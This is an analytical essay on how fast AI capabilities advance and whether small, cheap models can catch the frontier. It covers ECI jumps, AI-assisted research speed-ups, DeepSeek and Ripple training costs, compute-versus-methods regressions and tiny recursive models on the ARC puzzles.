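| o1 | December 2024 | ECI, against models without reasoning | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Exploit benchmarks | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's index, against its own models | 5 |
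| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Exploit benchmarks | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | ECI | less than 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ECI | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | ECI | 5 |

Each ECI figure is a model's distance above Epoch's trend line divided by the line's yearly rise. The figures for o1 and Fable 5 benefit from hindsight, because Epoch fitted the line for o1 to data that included later models and the line for Fable 5 to data that included Fable 5 itself.

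However, ten years is an almost impossible standard in a field that moves this fast. Suppose that in March 2023 OpenAI had released a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2 instead of GPT-4. It would have been 48 points better than GPT-4 and, at the rate of progress before reasoning models, about seven and a half years early. Even that would not count as a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' rule, although OpenAI would have had a model that the rest of the industry took more than three and a half years to match.

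To judge whether one group could overtake everyone else, it is more useful to compare its lead with the time rivals need to catch up. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted about six months, and OpenAI itself took at most five months to master the exploit benchmark on which Mythos Preview had excelled. A small team with a five-month lead would have to do something decisive in that time, such as use its system to improve the system further, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

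The number of months matters differently to people outside the field. A company that maintains old software doesn't fix it any faster when AI improves quickly. If attackers get a new ability seven months sooner than expected, defenders lose seven months of preparation, whether or not the change counts as a discontinuity.

### Why the scores jumped

Some of this could be chance. Each new record-holder has about a one-in-twenty chance of landing above Epoch's range, so over fourteen independent predictions the chance that at least one does is about even. Fable 5.2 alone is therefore weak evidence of a new trend. But chance is a poor explanation for the change in 2024, which appears in three measures and many models.

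An unusually large training run is a plausible explanation for Mythos Preview's jump. Todd notes that the model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Scaling up that much brings future progress forward, but Anthropic can't do it every few months. A large training run would also explain why Opus 4.7 stayed near the earlier trend, since a general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have helped that model too. However, nobody outside the company has a reliable figure for the compute, and Anthropic credited human research without giving details.

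Better methods clearly mattered for o1, and probably for later models. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to large bets on both initial training and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an improvement came from a better method or a larger training run, particularly when the method makes good use of more compute.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd doubts this, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He prefers an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Research also needs compute, which AI help does not increase, so Todd thinks overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as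 fast. The staff also had only weaker models to help them while they were building Mythos Preview. Six months of progress in two months is three times the normal pace, far more than a speed-up of this size could explain.

By the autumn the case for AI help was stronger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This is compatible with Todd's view of Mythos Preview, because the models Anthropic's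 researchers used had improved a good deal since the spring.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes rivals could gain at least part of its advantage by reading a report.

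## DeepSeek and Ripple: strong models on smaller budgets

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, was one of the companies that caught up with o1 in January 2025. It built its reasoning model, R1, on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which it said cost $5.6 million to train. Many people concluded that strong AI no longer needed a large budget.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

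The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 processors, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took just under two months, or 2.664 million processor-hours. Teaching the model to handle long texts took another 119,000 processor-hours, and the last stage, which prepared it to answer users, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

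DeepSeek says this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Because it is a rental price for processor time, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the cluster. These costs can exceed the cost of the final run. Renting 2,048 processors for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million.

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3. The team of ten would need a century to do this on its own few processors, but it could rent a cluster for two months instead. A start-up can raise the $5.6 million this takes, so by 2024 the price of one such run was no longer the main obstacle. The team would still have to know exactly what to run, which DeepSeek learned from experiments that the $5.6 million doesn't include.

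### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any given token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of each layer into many smaller networks (the experts). A scoring step sends each token to the few experts that suit it best. A conventional (or dense) network of the same total size uses every parameter on every token, so it would have needed about eighteen times the arithmetic, though it would probably also have been a better model.

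The scoring step tends to overload a few experts while the others learn little. Developers usually change the training objective to penalise uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's score slightly after every training step, lowering it if the expert had received too many tokens and raising it if the expert had received too few.

DeepSeek also did many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones and let the processors work faster. It scheduled the work so that processors exchanged data while they calculated, instead of stopping to wait for one another. V3 is also cheaper to run because it compresses the keys and values that a transformer normally stores for all the text it has read so far.

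All of this is consistent with the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million processor-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This makes the reported hours credible. It doesn't show whether V3 was unusually good for its compute, because the formulas predict compute requirements, not performance.

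### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek first tried training V3's base version to reason with almost no human guidance. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company used reinforcement learning with sixteen attempts at each problem, and rewarded correct final answers and a required layout. How strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt depends on how the attempt compares with the rest of its group:

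advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four of the sixteen attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek chose this method partly because it uses less compute than the usual alternative.

Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the gain came abruptly at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. They called this model R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, they added example conversations, further training on general questions and a reward for keeping to one language.

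The result supports the small-team view less than it seems to. Reinforcement learning brought out the reasoning, but training the base model had already taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek instead trained its smaller reasoning models on R1's answers.

### How far behind the open models are

DeepSeek released both models with open weights, so anyone can download their parameters and run or modify them. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released seven months earlier. It was less accurate on factual questions in English but scored higher on mathematics tests than every other model that didn't use long reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

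Epoch AI publishes capability scores alongside its estimates of training compute. The scores below come from an earlier version of its index, so they can differ by a couple of points from those given above for the same models.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
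| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained about four points in half a year with hardly any extra training compute. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese open-weight model, came within two points of GPT-5 five months later with about an eleventh of the compute. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and each score has an uncertainty of several points. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that compute alone determines a model's ability.

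Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about seven ECI points. By its next measurement, which Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards published in May 2026, the lag had widened slightly to four months and eight points.

The lag is longer in some subjects. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in cyber security in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI institute. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

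All these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and we can't infer from the 3.4-month lag how long GLM's developers will take to reach that score. The figures also don't compare small developers with large ones, since Alibaba and Meta release open-weight models too.

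### Ripple-65B Preview

Ricursive Intelligence, an American start-up that uses AI to design chips, released a cheaper open model in the autumn of 2026. Ripple-65B Preview has 65 billion parameters, and the company trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion), some 40% more than V3. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the full cost of research and development at $32 million.

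This figure is more informative than DeepSeek's because it includes preliminary experiments, data preparation and debugging as well as the final run. If Ripple's main training had cost as much per FLOP as V3's, it would have cost about $7.6 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Prices differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much the cost of the final run alone leaves out. The company doesn't list salaries among the expenses covered by the $32 million.

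Ricursive made nearly the opposite engineering choices to DeepSeek. It used a dense network and 16-bit or larger numbers, rather than DeepSeek's mixture of experts and 8-bit numbers, because a simpler system was easier to build and still kept the processors reasonably busy. It tested each design change on a series of models of increasing size. One change made no difference to the small models but helped at 4 billion parameters. Another helped the small models but not the 4-billion-parameter one, so Ricursive dropped it. A team that could run only the smallest tests would have made the wrong decision on both.

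A 4-billion-parameter model with all the changes matched the code-prediction performance of Olmo 3, a public recipe, with up to a sixteenth of the compute. Part of this gain came from putting more code in the training data, so it would be smaller for a general-purpose model. Ricursive found that the gain should grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

The company's main result is a score of 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The best earlier American open-weight model, Reflection's Beam, scored 80.1 with 501 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 63.8 with 975 billion. Ricursive estimates that Ripple cost a tenth as much as Beam, based on reports that Reflection had committed to pay $150 million a month for compute and had trained Beam for about two months. This comparison is weak because Reflection may have used some of that compute for other things.

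The comparison also leaves out Chinese models and every closed one. Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, puts Ripple behind Inkling 2 Small, another recent American model, on other tests. Inkling 2 Small only equals Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). On a newer version of the terminal test, Inkling 2 Small scored 13%, against 30% for Anthropic's mid-size Claude Sonnet 5.5, though it beat Sonnet on a different coding test. Ripple therefore seems well behind the best closed models in general ability, even if it is close to some of them at coding.

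Inkling 2 Small also writes about 150,000 tokens for each task in the index, nearly five times as many as Sonnet at the setting tested. A developer can save compute in training but then need more whenever someone uses the model.

Ricursive is small compared with OpenAI, but it has more money and experience than Yudkowsky's team in a basement. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, co-created the chip-design system AlphaChip. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced $35 million of initial funding in December 2025, and Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised the company, reported another $300 million the following month. The announcement of Ripple does not give the size of the team, but it thanks several outside groups whose public work the company built on. Ripple would presumably have cost more without that work.

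### How much of the frontier is compute?

A few striking models can't settle how much compute matters in general. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted so that guessing earns zero. Their regression divides each model's score into parts:

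ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

The left side is the log-odds of the score *y*, which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. *C* is training compute. The term *δ* covers improvements shared by all developers from one period to the next, *ν* covers the developer's own methods, and *ε* covers differences between individual models that the other terms don't explain.

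The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Improvements shared across the field added 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would have taken 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

The top score in the data rose from 30.2%, by Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, by GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The extra compute therefore added 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000, or 2.9, to the log-odds of the score, while the shared methods added 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5, or 0.7. The better methods alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 46%, and the extra compute alone would have raised it to about 89%.

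Mertens and his colleagues did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The first was Google's Flan-UL2 and the last was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth as much compute.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models | Smallest models above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
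| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, better methods made up for having 98% less compute. With small developers included, the compute needed to pass 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Developers also varied widely in how much they got from the same compute. The most efficient matched typical small developers with about a sixtieth of the compute. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3 times, which is surprising given its reputation, but the regression doesn't measure several of its savings, which made each FLOP cheaper without reducing the number of FLOP. Even within a single company, the models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so one good recipe could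 help a small team a lot.

### How firm is the 80% to 90%?

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and it looks too high. Mertens and his colleagues use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model known for its enormous training run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute rose about 630-fold and its contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still three times the contribution of shared methods. Compute also remained the largest factor when the researchers repeated the analysis without the sixteen models whose compute figures came from the same source.

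A greater weakness is that the effect of compute varied between models. Among the 61 largest from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, while shared methods added 0.80. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute adds 1.7, about twice as much as shared methods, which is a much smaller lead than in the headline result. However, 61 models is a small sample.

The data have other limits. The main analysis uses a single exam, MMLU-Pro, though a second analysis with a mathematics test gave compute a similar share, about three-quarters. Most of the 809 models are adapted from about 200 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of them, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier. The data stop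 in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming dominant, so the result describes the period of GPT-4 better than that of Claude Fable 5.2.

### Small models with large teachers

Part of a small model's efficiency can also come from a larger model. In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller one on the answers. Learning from finished solutions takes much less compute than discovering them, but the solutions exist only because someone trained the large model first. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 10²², a chart of ability against compute places the small model at 10²². The chart leaves out the large model's compute, so the small model's ability seems to depend much less on scale than it does.

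Minitron 4B, the model that needed a fiftieth of the compute, is an example. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training the rest on the original model's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is only enough to train it on about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently leaves out the original model's training. Microsoft, which has one of the largest efficiency advantages in the regression, trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, but their data can't separate the effect of teacher models from that of better design.

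DeepSeek also used a teacher model, from its R1 series, to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning during the last stage of training. That stage accounts for $10,000 of the $5.6 million total, which excludes the cost of training the teacher. Developers train much larger models this way too. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final training of Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Ricursive generated its own data for the later stages of Ripple's training but doesn't say which models it used.

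Distillation works well for catching up with the best existing models but poorly for surpassing them. DeepSeek's researchers argue that a model trained to imitate human reasoning can't easily get beyond its human examples, and a student that only imitates another model has the same problem. Reinforcement learning can take the student further, but the developer then has to bear the cost of discovery that distillation had avoided.

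### Which gaps close

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer with a fixed budget will eventually catch up with one that keeps spending more. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. The terms come from an earlier paper by Gundlach and others on the idea that meek models will inherit the earth.

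Both developers benefit from better chips and better shared methods, so the effective compute of the fixed-budget developer still grows, by a factor *a* each year. The frontier developer also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor *b*. If both start at *C*₀, a performance measure *P* is meek when

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

Every measure with a maximum is meek. For a measure without one, the test is whether it grows more slowly than log log *C*. Provided that its growth is regular enough, it is meek if and only if

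*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞

The double logarithm is the boundary because the logarithm of each developer's compute grows by a steady amount every year, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at log *b* / log *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so a measure that grows exactly like log log *C* keeps a constant gap. Log log *C* grows extremely slowly, so most unbounded measures that people care about grow faster than it and are mighty.

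Fogelson and colleagues estimate that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year for the same money and methods by 2.8, while frontier developers multiply their spending by 3. That makes *a* about 3.8 and *b* about 11.4. The fixed-budget developer then passes through the same stages as the frontier developer at about 55% of the speed. Suppose both start with a model whose time horizon is one hour. If the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for past models, the two developers compare as follows:

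| Years later | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 11 hours | 4 hours | 89% | 75% |
| 5 | 380 hours | 26 hours | 99.4% | 94% |
| 10 | 145,000 hours | 680 hours | almost 100% | 99.6% |

After ten years, someone who wants reliable help with hour-long jobs will hardly notice the difference in success rate between the smaller developer's models and the frontier developer's. Someone who wants to hand over a project of several months will need the frontier developer, whose models have a longer horizon. Even the gap in success rate widens from nothing to 14 points in the first two years before it begins to close. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether such trends will continue for ten years.

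At 55% of the frontier's speed, a developer that started level would be about eleven months behind after two years and more than two years behind after five. Open-weight developers have stayed only three or four months behind on general ability, probably by spending more themselves and by learning from the frontier developers' models. A team working entirely on its own with a fixed budget could not do either of these things.

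Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, so a model that trails the best ones can cause them once it reaches that level. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who can download the model can attempt this without training anything. The existence of a better model elsewhere matters little for such harms, unless defenders use it to close the security holes first.

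Overtaking the frontier is different because it depends on rank. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a winner-take-all contest, the larger developer can keep winning even as its margin shrinks towards zero. Their model assumes that everyone shares the same methods, so it doesn't cover a small team with a secret, but the growth rates still suggest how good the secret would have to be. If the team started level with the frontier developer and kept a tenfold gain to itself, the frontier developer's extra spending would cancel that gain in about two years. The team wouldn't start level, though. Ripple used about a fourteenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, a model that was already fifteen months old.

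## Very small models on the ARC puzzles

Ripple and DeepSeek-V3 are cheap only by comparison with the largest models. In 2025 two research groups reported that models thousands of times smaller had beaten several well-known language models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

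### The puzzles

Each puzzle gives two or three example pairs of coloured grids, then a new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the new input. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle whose input has two small panels with a grey column between them. The output is a single panel that marks only the cells filled in both, and the solver has to work out without instructions that it should lay one panel over the other.

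Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes almost no factual knowledge or language, so training on more text should help little. People find the puzzles fairly easy. In a study cited in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average online worker solved 77% of the public test puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has long said that scale alone would not be enough to solve it. After testing the main reasoning models in 2025, it announced that "we still need new ideas for AGI!"

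ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts a system into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles hidden because the answers to the public ones are online.

### Two tiny models

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, it consists of two small networks that run in a loop. The fast network updates its working state *z*_L several times, and then the slow network updates its own state *z*_H once:

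*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*), repeated; then *z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L)

Here *x* is the puzzle's input. An outer loop then runs the whole process again from where it stopped, up to sixteen times, and training corrects the answer after every pass. Reusing the same parameters gives the model many steps of calculation without making it larger.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, and Wang and colleagues compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison favored HRM, because its score came from the public puzzles and o3-mini's came from the hidden ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden puzzles. That run covered 100 puzzles and cost $148.50, including training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's larger o3 had already scored 53% in May. HRM scored only 2% on the second version of the test, and ARC Prize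 generally treats scores below 5% as noise.

Four months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's laboratory in Montreal published a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network revises a set of working notes six times, uses them to revise its answer, and repeats. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports scores of 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both versions but was well behind xAI's Grok 4. Training took about three days on four H100 processors, which would cost roughly $576 at $2 per processor-hour. Running at full speed for that long, those processors could have performed about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of what DeepSeek-V3's training took.

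### Taking HRM apart

ARC Prize's researchers changed HRM one part at a time to find out which part produced its score. They first replaced the pair of networks that gave the model its name with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and it used less compute. When both models ran the outer loop only once, they did equally well.

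The researchers then varied the number of passes through the outer loop. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered mostly during training. A model trained with up to sixteen passes but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass.

Next they removed the training puzzles that HRM would not be tested on. It had originally learned from the examples in 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test. The rules allow this because the answers to the test inputs stayed hidden. When HRM was trained on only those 400 puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%, about three-quarters of the original.

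Sapient also trained HRM on altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating and flipping the grids and swapping their colours. Sapient used a thousand copies per puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

So most of HRM's performance came from the outer loop and from training on altered copies of the test puzzles. The two-speed design, which Wang and colleagues had modelled on the brain, contributed little. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mainly learns a separate procedure for each puzzle. When it answers, it is given the input grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the examples, so it must have learned in training what that label means. It can't be used on a new puzzle without more training.

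TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy drops to zero if the label is blank or random. The labels also make the model larger than its 7 million parameters suggest. Each label is a list of 512 trained numbers, so 960 puzzles with a thousand copies of each could add as many as 490 million more.

Even the loop may be unnecessary for ARC. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, independent researcher mvakde describes training an ordinary transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model matched TRM's score without recursion, though it did use labels and altered copies. When it had to learn each puzzle separately, its score fell to 24%.

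### BDH-CQ and the large models since

Pathway, an AI company, removed the need to train on each new puzzle. Its BDH-CQ model, announced in August 2026, has 150 million parameters, which stay fixed while it solves a puzzle. The model reads the puzzle's examples one after another into a memory, then works on the new input through repeated internal calculation, without writing out its reasoning.

BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200 processor, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Engdahl and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting and cost $0.04 a puzzle. After OpenAI cut its prices, BDH-CQ was still about 11 times cheaper.

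That ratio compares Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's retail price. It also leaves out training, for which Pathway discloses neither the compute nor the full recipe. In another set of runs in the same paper, the 29.5% score cost $0.0027 a puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper than Luna. If mvakde's 70 cents covers the 400 public puzzles, his transformer scored higher for less than $0.0027 a puzzle, with training included. Unlike his transformer, though, BDH-CQ can start on an unfamiliar puzzle at once.

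| System | Date of result | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | undisclosed | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| HRM, public puzzles | June 2025 | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 2025 | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | by October 2025 | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | by October 2025 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| TRM, public puzzles | October 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
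| GPT-5.6 Luna, low setting | July 2026 | undisclosed | 34.2% | – |
| BDH-CQ, public puzzles | August 2026 | 150 million | 29.5% | – |

Luna at its low setting is a cheap option, so its results are a poor guide to what large models can now do. The best large models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden tasks, at a cost of $26,000. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's supporting software in place of ARC Prize's.

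The competition results of December 2026 are more encouraging for small teams than those of any of the tiny models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from the previous year's best of 24.03%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, entrants can spend only $50 on compute for 120 puzzles. That limit covers solving the test puzzles, but not the compute that went into a model beforehand, whether the entrant trained it or downloaded it.

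### Is any of this a general method?

Byrnes expects a new paradigm, and these models could be early signs of one, but a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of that. The evidence would be stronger if the same design worked on quite different problems, if its advantage lasted as the model grew, and if other people could reproduce the result.

The looping models do work on some other problems. TRM solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 85.3% of a set of large mazes, while the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues had tried solved none. The loop seems to matter more on these puzzles than on ARC. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a model without the loop and got 18% on the Sudokus and 8% on the mazes. But each task needed its own training, and the version of TRM that did best on Sudoku scored zero on the mazes.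 Conventional programs already solve both kinds of puzzle, and Sapient used one to grade the difficulty of its Sudokus.

The models also generalize only to a limited extent. Shakhvalieva and colleagues asked TRM to fill in the missing plus, minus, times and divide signs in arithmetic problems. It got 98.8% right when the result was within the range it had seen in training (0 to 101), but only 36.2% when the result was between 102 and 201. Their improved model, with 13.6 million parameters, got 71.2% right in the higher range. It also scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but only 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

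BDH-CQ is similarly uneven. It made no mistakes when extending a line or copying a shape further than in any of its examples. When sorting coloured bars by height, it was nearly always right with up to five bars, but was right only once in 24 tries with eight.

Making these models bigger has not helped so far. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved its inner loop to keep the compute similar, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also doubled their model's layers and found no consistent gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. But Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorised its thousand training puzzles, in which case the cause would be a shortage of data. Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only at scale, so these results don't settle whether larger versions would do better.

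TRM has replicated well. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained it with a slightly different recipe and got 88.3% on the Sudokus. They then built a version with one state and one loop, which beat TRM's published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4 points. Dozens of researchers have adopted the design since 2025. BDH-CQ is harder to judge. Auditors from New York University and the Bielik AI project reproduced its score without access to its parameters, but they also co-wrote Pathway's paper.

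### Scaling up in 2026

In May 2026 Sapient released HRM-Text, a language model that uses its design and has a billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*HRM-Text*, 2026) trained it in 46 hours on 16 H100 processors for about $1,472. The training took about 10²¹ FLOP, which the team of ten could run in twelve days. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, in the same range as open models with two to seven billion parameters that had used roughly 100 to 430 times as much compute.

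Most of this saving didn't come from the looping design. Instead of ordinary web text, Sapient used questions paired with answers, and it tested each further change with the compute held equal:

| Model and training method | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6% |
| The same, predicting only the answers | 47.7% |
| The same, also reading each question in both directions | 53.2% |
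| HRM design with both changes | 60.7% |

The two changes in training added 12.6 points, and the HRM design added another 7.5. The design's advantage was only about four points over a larger transformer trained with the same compute. Some of the answers HRM-Text was trained on came from reasoning models, with the reasoning removed, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of training those models.

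A gain of four to eight points on a language test is still more than the ARC ablation suggested. Nobody has shown whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale, and Wang and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They had less success with TRM, which became unstable at a billion parameters, probably because they had cut the number of loops to save compute. SavantCapital's *HRM-MoE* extends HRM-Text to 5.4 billion parameters but uses only about 1.2 billion of them on each token, so it hardly tests the effect of more compute.

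Pathway has scaled its design the furthest. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments with models of 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, in which the design followed "Transformer-like scaling laws", but they publish no figures. If the scaling exponent is about the same as a transformer's, the design could reduce the compute needed only by a fixed factor.

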